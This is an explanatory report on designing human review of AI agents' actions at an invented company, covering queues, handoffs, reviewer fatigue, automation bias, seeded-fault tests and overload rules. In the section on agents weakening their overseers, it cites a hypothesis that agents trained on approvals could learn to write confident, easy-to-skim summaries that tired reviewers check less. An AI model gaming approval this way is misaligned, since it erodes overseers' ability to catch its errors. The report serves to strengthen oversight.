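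Song, Armony and Roels (2024) reproduced the basic finding in two online experiments set in healthcare, so it is not unique to that hospital. In *Pooling Queues with Strategic Servers*, Armony, Roels and Song (2021) had already analysed the effect with game theory, the mathematics of how people act when their results depend on each other's choices. According to NYU Stern, they concluded that individual queues shorten waits only in knowledge-intensive work where people feel that a customer is personally theirs.

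The invented company should be cautious about copying the hospital. The published figures imply that the average patient of medium severity waited about 45 minutes and stayed nearly four hours. Most of the stay came after the wait, when a doctor could shorten it by chasing results or discharging the patient promptly. A refund takes only 16 minutes of work once a reviewer opens it, so there is much less for ownership to improve.

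With a shared queue, an item takes about 26 minutes on average from arrival to first-line decision. With individual queues, it would take 51 minutes, even if having their own queues made reviewers 17% faster. Reviewers would have to cut handling time by a third, from 16 minutes to less than 11, to match the shared queue. If they did, the company would have to make sure they weren't just reading less.

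### When reviewers choose their own order

Reviewers with several items waiting often choose which to do next. Doing short items first can seem sensible because it shortens the average wait. If one item takes 5 minutes and another takes 30, a reviewer who starts with the short one finishes them after 5 and 35 minutes, an average of 20. Starting with the long one gives an average of 32.5.

Ibanez, Clark and Staats (2018) examined such choices in *Discretionary Task Ordering*, using 2.4 million diagnoses by doctors who read medical images. The doctors tended to depart from the given order to group similar images or do the quickest first, and did so more as they gained experience.

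Reordering their work made the doctors slower. The hospital system assigned images to doctors' queues at random, so the researchers could use chance differences between queues to separate the effect of reordering from the effect of difficult days, when doctors might do most of their reordering. Doing the shortest tasks first was especially harmful to productivity, although the loss shrank with experience.

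Doctors worked faster when several similar images happened to arrive together, probably because they didn't have to switch between kinds of case. But they worked more slowly when they grouped similar images themselves. The researchers conclude that doctors lost more time by departing from the order than they saved through repetition.

If first-line reviewers in the invented company spent one minute choosing each item, handling time would rise to 17 minutes and the average wait would rise from 10.5 minutes to about 28. Software could group similar refunds and give each reviewer the next item, so that reviewers would not have to choose and would switch between different kinds of case much less. The company should still put urgent items first and check whether reviewers become careless after twenty similar cases, because the study's main results concern speed.

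### One owner or several stages

For routine items, the evidence and the arithmetic both support a shared queue, where the next free reviewer takes an item and completes the whole first-line review. Whoever opens an item is responsible for it from then on. This resembles the hospital's old system, except that the next item goes to someone who is free.

Cases that last for days need a named owner much earlier. If an agent has paid the wrong supplier, somebody has to write to the supplier, wait for an answer, phone the bank and correct the accounts. In a shared queue, a different person might pick up the case after each reply and read it from the beginning. If four people each spent ten minutes reading it, that would take 40 minutes of staff time, and they could all still miss that the supplier had promised an answer by Tuesday.

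Assigning each case to an owner causes its own delays when the owner is ill or overloaded. The company can limit these delays by returning a case to the shared queue if the owner hasn't acted on it for a day.

### Generalists or specialists within the team

The company could also divide its first-line reviewers by subject. Suppose two of the nine on duty review the 40 daily supplier payments and the other seven review the 200 refunds. If each review takes 16 minutes, payments would wait 13 minutes on average and refunds 41. The average wait across all items would be about 37 minutes, compared with 10.5 when all nine review both kinds.

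Specialising would usually make people faster. If both groups needed only 10% less time per item, the average wait would fall to about 9 minutes, slightly less than with generalists. The company can test for this gain in a trial of a few weeks, as long as it also measures catch rates. The best reason to specialise may be that people who see supplier invoices every day are better at recognising forged ones.

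A mixed arrangement avoids much of the risk. Reviewers concentrate on one kind of item but help with the other when their own queue is empty. They need enough practice with both kinds, or the helpers will escalate more cases to the specialists, who are already overloaded.

### What should accompany an escalation

Besides the context packet, the specialist needs to know why the case has arrived. The five parts of I-PASS, which MDedge lists, could be adapted like this for the 1,900 euro refund:

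| Part of I-PASS | What the first-line reviewer could write |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | 1,900 euros, hard to recover once paid; the customer expects an answer today |
| Patient summary | The customer returned the goods on time but asked for the refund after the deadline |
| Action list | Decide whether to grant an exception; I have not checked the card company's records |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | If the card company has already repaid the customer, refuse |
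| Synthesis by receiver | The specialist restates the open question and confirms who will check the card records |

The specialist would have learned about the missing check from the third row, and the last row would have settled who had to make it. A form can't guarantee this, because a reviewer who never thinks of the card company won't list it as unchecked. A fixed list of checks for each kind of item would help.

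If each confirmation conversation took 2.5 minutes, as a handoff did in the hospitals, 36 escalations a day would use an hour and a half of the specialists' twelve hours. The conversation would save time overall if it shortened a 25-minute decision by more than 2.5 minutes. For simple exceptions, a written note is probably enough, and the specialist can phone when something is unclear.

The specialist should also send the decision and the reason back to the first-line reviewer. Otherwise the reviewer can't learn which cases she could have decided herself, and the escalation rate stays the same.

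### Changing shifts

Most items at the invented company take 16 minutes, so reviewers can avoid most handoffs between shifts by finishing the items they have opened. The doctors in the California hospital received no new patients in the last two hours of a shift, and the next doctor started two hours before the previous one left. Reviewers could stop taking new items 20 minutes before their shift ends. If this left each of the twelve reviewers idle for ten minutes, the team would lose two hours of reviewing time a day and utilisation would rise from 0.89 to 0.91.

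A cut-off can encourage people to slow down just before it. Song and colleagues suspected that doctors under the old system did this because patients still in the waiting room would go to a colleague. The company could check for this by comparing handling times just before the cut-off with those earlier in the day. Longer times might also mean that reviewers are tired, which is a reason to shorten the shift.

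But shorter shifts also mean more handoffs of long cases. Limits on doctors' working hours have almost certainly increased the number of handoffs per patient at US teaching hospitals, according to AHRQ PSNet (2014), a patient-safety site. The extra handoffs matter for a team that spends days investigating what an agent did, but hardly at all for one that mostly reviews refunds.

An open case should stay with the same reviewer if it can safely wait until she returns. If it can't, for example because a flagged agent is still running, she should hand it over in a conversation before she leaves. She remains responsible for the case until her colleague confirms taking it over.

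## Checking that faster review still catches errors

Context packets, fewer items and reorganised teams can all shorten the invented company's queues, but so can reviewers who approve everything without reading it. The company therefore has to measure the catch rate separately.

### How review fails unnoticed

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests even when it is wrong. A reviewer who has seen an agent match a hundred invoices correctly may barely look at the next match. *Approval fatigue* comes from the number of requests, so it can affect even a reviewer who distrusts the agent. Both lead to quick approvals, but sending people fewer items mainly helps with fatigue, because a rested reviewer may still trust the agent too much.

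Rare faults make both problems worse. Each of the company's twelve reviewers handles about 20 items a day, one of them faulty. If the agents improve until only one item in 200 is faulty, a reviewer will see a faulty item about once every ten working days. In visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and reviewers may do something similar. The company would still be better off, since at most 1.2 faults a day could get through, compared with 3.6 now, when reviewers catch 70%. But it might be paying for 64 hours of review a day that caught almost nothing.

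Turan simulated how fatigue could make extra review harmful. He assumed that a reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional action, down to a minimum of 20%. The simulation used 125 agent actions, most chosen to be difficult. When 64% of the actions went to the reviewer, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when all of the actions did. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the fatigue curve he assumed.

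### The argument that agents weaken their overseers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) attributes much of this to how developers design agents. Developers mostly judge agents by speed, accuracy and throughput. Users have to supervise the agent while doing their own work, and it produces more information than anyone can follow. Because the agent does most of the work, people also get less practice and lose the skills they need to notice its mistakes.

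The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial control rooms in 1983 and called it an "irony of automation". As a system does more by itself, its operators become less prepared for its failures.

Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train agents on them, tired reviewers will reward whatever is easiest to approve. The agents would then learn to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and reviewers would check even less.

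Their position paper draws on earlier research and includes no experiment of its own. The evidence for automation bias is extensive, but the evidence for lost skills is less direct. It includes a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. For agents, the paper relies heavily on users' own accounts and on interviews such as those by Dhanorkar and colleagues. It calls the training loop "potential" and reports no case of it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes applying Bainbridge's idea to software agents as "analogical rather than measured". The claim that overseeing agents makes people worse at oversight is therefore a plausible hypothesis.

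Some object that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. This is a good reason to expect adapting to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail. Others object that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The researchers partly agree, but point out that no display can help a reviewer who is exhausted or doesn't understand the subject.

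Many of their recommendations, including breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice doing the work without AI, make sense even if the hypothesis is wrong. An hour of practice a week for each first-line reviewer would take about 3% of the invented company's reviewing time. The company could also test the hypothesis by measuring the same reviewers' catch rates again after six months and a year.

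### Patent examiners with less time

The evidence is better on what happens when reviewers get less time for each item. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, studied the US Patent Office, which expects examiners to work faster as they rise through the civil-service grades. Each promotion cuts the time allotted by about 10 to 15%.

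| Grade | Hours per application, compound tools | Hours per application, artificial intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 |

The researchers compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, across more than a million applications. The office generally assigns these at random within a technical field, so senior examiners shouldn't get easier applications.

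Examiners granted more patents after each promotion. Their grant rate at GS-14 was 18.6 percentage points higher than at GS-7, or 10.3 points higher after an adjustment for years of experience. They also searched less for earlier inventions and rejected fewer applications for obviousness, which takes especially long to justify. Frakes and Wasserman found signs that the additional patents were weaker. Inventions patented in the US after such promotions were less likely to win patents in both Europe and Japan, where the offices spend more on each application.

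Besides changing the time allowed, promotion to the highest grades lets examiners sign decisions without a senior colleague's approval. But grant rates also rose after lower promotions, where supervision stayed the same. Grant rates tended to fall when examiners stayed at one grade for years, so growing experience or higher pay alone can't easily explain the increases after promotion.

It is harder to tell how many of the additional grants were mistakes. Wilson-deGrazia (2019), in *Empirical Essays in Innovation Economics*, offers a more favourable explanation for part of the pattern. He and two colleagues studied applications that examiners allowed in their first decision. These allowances became more common with seniority, and the researchers attributed most of the increase to learning. They concluded that experienced examiners had learned to amend an application so that they could allow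 it at once, without lowering the quality of the examination. However, quality differed between junior examiners and those at GS-14. The work later appeared in a journal as deGrazia, Pairolero and Teodorescu (2021), *Examination incentives, learning, and patent office outcomes*. Wilson-deGrazia did much of his research while working at the Patent Office, so he had access to internal data but also a connection to the organisation he was assessing.

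Both explanations could be partly right, since first decisions account for only some grants. Less time probably led to some wrong grants, but the full rise of 10 to 19 points probably overstates their number.

US patent law also makes errors more likely to be wrongful grants, because an examiner who can't give a reason for rejecting an application must grant it. Many approval screens similarly favor approval if approving takes one click and refusing requires an explanation. For items where a fault would be serious, the invented company could ask reviewers to name the evidence they checked before they approve. It should also be careful with time limits, since research on drug-approval deadlines suggests that they may also lead to mistaken approvals.

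### A queueing model of AI-assisted work

AI can reduce the average work per item and still make items wait longer. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, explain this with a model in which a team either does each item manually or checks an AI draft. Some errors escape the check and return as rework. The average wait before the team starts an item is

W = λq / (2C(C − λm))

Here λ is the number of items that arrive per hour, C is the hours of human attention available per hour, and m is the average time an item needs from people, including rework. The *second moment*, q, is the average of the squares of those times.

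Squaring gives long items much more weight, so one four-hour item adds as much to the second moment as sixteen one-hour items. Long items matter because everything that arrives during their review has to wait. The term C − λm is the team's spare capacity.

In an invented example, a team has one hour of attention available per hour. Manual items take one hour on average, with a second moment of 1.25. Checking an AI draft takes 0.3 hours, but 10% of the items later need another 4 hours of rework. For AI-assisted items,

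m = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 4.3 = 0.7

q = 0.9 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 4.3² = 1.93

| | Manual work | Checking AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention per item | 1 hour | 0.7 hours |
| Second moment | 1.25 | 1.93 |
| Average wait at 0.5 arrivals an hour | 0.63 hours | 0.74 hours |
| Average wait at 0.9 arrivals an hour | 5.6 hours | 2.3 hours |

At 0.5 arrivals an hour, AI saves 30% of the work but lengthens the wait, because the team has plenty of spare time with either method and the occasional 4.3-hour item blocks the queue. At 0.9 arrivals, manual work leaves only a tenth of the team's time free, so the saving matters more than the long items. The two methods give the same wait at about 0.64 arrivals an hour.

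The wait in this formula ends when someone starts the item. If handling time is included, the average item takes 1.44 hours with AI and 1.63 without it, even at 0.5 arrivals an hour. In this example, AI therefore lengthens the wait without lengthening the total time.

This is a theoretical result, and Bartolucci and Vivo didn't test it on a real team. They treat the team as one pool of attention, so their model can't represent AI relieving first-line reviewers while overloading specialists. Like Erlang C, it assumes that items arrive independently.

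### Why busy reviewers check less

The same model provides a reason for reviewers to become less careful under pressure even if they are neither tired nor biased. Each minute spent on one item delays all the items behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that a reviewer can roughly judge an AI draft's risk at a glance. To keep the combined cost of errors and delay as low as possible, the reviewer should check the draft only if its probability of error exceeds

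θ / (κK)

Here θ is the cost of using an hour of the reviewer's time, including the delay to other items. K is the loss if an error gets through, and κ measures how quickly checking finds errors. If the probability of error, π, is above the threshold, the best length for the check is

(1/κ) × ln(κKπ/θ)

where ln is the natural logarithm. When the queue gets longer, θ rises, so the reviewer should skip more items and also spend less time on the others.

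Suppose a missed error costs $2,000 and κ is 4.5 per hour, so that 16 minutes of checking catches 70% of errors. If reviewers' time costs $60 an hour, they should check any item with more than a 0.67% chance of error, and spend 16 minutes on an item with a 2.2% chance. If congestion doubles the cost of their time to $120 an hour, the threshold doubles to 1.33%. Reviewers should then spend less than seven minutes on the item with a 2.2% chance of error, which lowers their chance of catching an error in it from 70% to 40%.

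Busy periods may also bring riskier work, such as unusual payments at the end of a quarter. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's calculations, risky drafts become more common while the total number of drafts arriving stays the same. The extra checking lengthens the queue, and the threshold for checking a draft rises from about 11% to 33%.

If this is why reviewers check less, they need fewer items or more colleagues, and training them to resist automation bias won't help much. The calculation also assumes that reviewers give errors their full weight. But reviewers who hear every complaint about delay and seldom learn about missed faults will probably check even less than the calculated optimum.

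### When AI relieves an overloaded team

AI can stop an overloaded team's queue from growing only if checking plus expected rework takes less human time than doing the work manually:

r + pR < M

Here r is the checking time, p the probability that an error escapes and causes rework, R the average rework time, and M the average time for manual work. In the example, the left side is 0.3 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.7 hours, compared with one hour for manual work. The saving would disappear if 17.5% of items needed rework instead of 10%.

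The team must also use AI for enough of its items. If A is the total human time for an AI-assisted item, the share has to be greater than

(λM − C) / (λ(M − A))

With 1.2 arrivals an hour, more than 56% of items must go through AI. At 1.43 or more, even using AI for everything wouldn't be enough.

The calculation is easy to get wrong if somebody else does the rework. A team that counts only its own 0.3 hours per item will believe it can handle 3.3 items an hour. If accountants then spend four hours correcting one item in ten, the company needs 0.7 hours per item, more than twice what the team reports.

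### Testing the catch rate

The most direct way to find out whether reviewers still catch faults is to give them items with known faults. Reid and colleagues recommend doing this under normal working conditions and comparing the results with what people find when they have enough time. The invented company could proceed as follows:

1. Collect faults that people discovered late, including near misses, and turn them into test items by changing the names, dates and amounts. Add some sound items that look suspicious, so that rejecting everything unusual doesn't produce a good score.
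2. Ask someone outside the review team to place the items in the ordinary queue over several weeks, on busy days as well as quiet ones. Make sure the payment system can't carry them out if a reviewer approves them.
3. Record each decision and the reason for it. A reviewer who rejects a forged invoice because of a spelling mistake hasn't recognised the forgery.
4. Give the same items to comparable reviewers who have not seen them, with no queue and as much time as they want.

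If reviewers catch 70% of faults under normal load and 90% without time pressure, the workload is probably causing the misses. If they catch 70% in both conditions, adding reviewers is unlikely to help, and the company should look at the evidence in the context packets or at reviewer training.

Another check is to have experienced reviewers re-examine a random sample of real items that the team approved, without hurrying or seeing any notes on the original decision. Suppose they find three faults in 200 items. The team approves about 232 items a day, so about 3.5 faults a day get through. If the team correctly rejects 8.4 faulty items a day, its catch rate is about 71%. With only three faults in the sample, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 92%. Re-examining 200 items at half an hour each also takes 100 hours, and even unhurried reviewers miss some faults.

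*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring the quality of intervention and recovery as well as detection. A reviewer may correctly refuse a payment that has already gone out, so the company should use a test account to check that a refusal stops the action.

A new version of the agent is a good reason to repeat the test. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

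### How much a small test can show

Suppose reviewers catch 35 of 50 seeded faults, or 70%. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a percentage, is

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where s is the share caught, n is the number of seeded faults, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here it runs from about 56% to 81%.

If reviewers catch only 30 of 50 the next time, the drop from 70% to 60% could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size, the company would need about 360 seeded faults in each period, which would take more than three months at five a day. About 95 would be enough to detect a drop from 70% to 50%. A small test can therefore reveal a severe drop in the share of faults caught, but it can't confirm that a new process catches as many as the old one.

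It is even less informative about individual reviewers. Fifty faults spread over twelve reviewers is about four each, and a reviewer with a true catch rate of 70% will miss two in a row 9% of the time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test item could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. A break is a minor disruption and may be reasonable after one miss, but a bad performance review would not be.

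The test can also change the behaviour it measures. Five seeded faults a day raise the number of faulty items from 12 to 17, which probably makes little difference. If only one real item a day were faulty, the same test would make faults six times as common, and reviewers might become more alert than usual. The measured catch rate would then be too high. However, a company might want to continue seeding faults to keep reviewers more alert.

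### Reviewers who recognise the test items

Reviewers may learn to recognise test items, for example because the customer has no earlier orders or the same altered bank account appears every month. Colleagues also warn each other. If reviewers recognise and catch ten of the 50 seeded faults, and catch 25 of the other 40, they will score 70%, but their catch rate for faults they don't recognise as tests is 62.5%.

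It helps to base test items on many different real cases, give them realistic histories and use each one only once. The company can also ask reviewers afterwards which items they thought were tests. If they pick out the tests much more often than chance, the result isn't reliable.

Teams can also check the catch rate for seeded faults against real faults found after approval. If the catch rate rises from 70% to 90% and the agents' error rate hasn't changed, the share of approved real items that later prove faulty should fall. If that share stays the same, reviewers have probably become better at spotting tests.

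The company should tell reviewers that it uses test items, but not which ones. Secret tests would damage trust once somebody discovered them, and the tests work even when reviewers know about them. Rewarding high scores would be unwise because it would give reviewers a reason to look for signs of a test instead of faults.

### Signals between tests

Seeded tests take weeks to produce a result, so the company also needs measures it can follow every day. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, for complex items that take no longer than simple ones, and for reviewers who stop asking for more evidence. Any of these signals can have a harmless explanation.

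| Change in the records | Possible problem | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More silent approvals | Reviewers have stopped reading | Items have become more routine |
| Shorter decision times | Reviewers look at less evidence | Context packets save searching |
| Complex items take no longer than simple ones | Reviewers skim everything | The complex items arrive with better evidence |
| Reviewers reject fewer items | Reviewers defer to the agent | The agents make fewer mistakes |
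| More rework | More faults get through | People have become better at finding old faults |

Several changes together are more informative than one. If decision times fall after the company introduces context packets but reviewers still open the original records, they are probably spending less time searching. If decision times fall and reviewers also stop opening the records and approve more items without comment, the company should bring forward the next seeded test. At the customer-support company where software took over much of the review, for example, the share of code changes with a written human comment fell while total output tripled.

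To measure rework properly, the company has to link each correction to the original item and count it in the week that item was first reviewed. Recent weeks will look better than they are because some of their faults haven't surfaced yet. To compare weeks fairly, the company can count only the rework found within a fixed period after each review, such as 60 days.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that these measures are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may use them to judge staff. People will then change their behaviour to suit the measure. If the company penalises short decision times, for example, reviewers can leave an item open while they do something else. Reporting most of these figures for the whole team is safer.

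### A rule for overload

The company also has to decide what happens when more items arrive than reviewers can check properly. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer for each risk level and time period. If the load exceeds that maximum, the system must add delay, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

The invented company's twelve reviewers can examine 270 items a day at 16 minutes each. It might set the limit at 21 items per reviewer, or 252 in total, to leave room for difficult cases. If 330 items arrived one day, the reviewers could finish them all only by cutting the average review to 13 minutes. Under the rule, the company would pause the agents that propose small refunds, which might remove 100 items and bring the total to 230.

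The right response depends on the item. A supplier payment can usually wait until the next day. If a monitor has flagged an agent that is still sending payments, the company should pause that agent until someone has reviewed the flag. Pausing every agent would be excessive because one unclear case could then block unrelated low-risk work, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out. The system should never approve an item just because its waiting time has run out.

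The company should set the rule in advance, because a manager deciding during a busy afternoon will be under pressure to keep payments moving. If nobody decides, reviewers will probably start checking less, which will lower the company's standards.

Some responses also need preparation. Extra reviewers can help the same day only if the company has already trained people in other departments and their managers have agreed to release them. Engineers need to make sure they can pause one kind of agent without stopping the rest. Departments are more likely to accept a pause if they agreed beforehand which of their agents would stop first.

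The company should base the limit on workload rather than catch rate, because it can count items every hour but may need months to detect a drop in the catch rate. Seeded tests on days with different workloads can help it choose the limit. Small tests won't identify the exact workload at which reviewers start to miss more faults, so the company should start with a cautious limit and raise it only if the catch rate doesn't fall.

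The rule should also state when normal work resumes, for example once the oldest item has waited less than an hour. Restarting all the paused agents at once could overload the team again, so the company should restart them gradually. Only a named manager who isn't responsible for the agents' output should be able to override the rule, and that manager should record the reason each time. If overrides become frequent, the company either has too few reviewers for the work it gives its agents or has set the limit too low.
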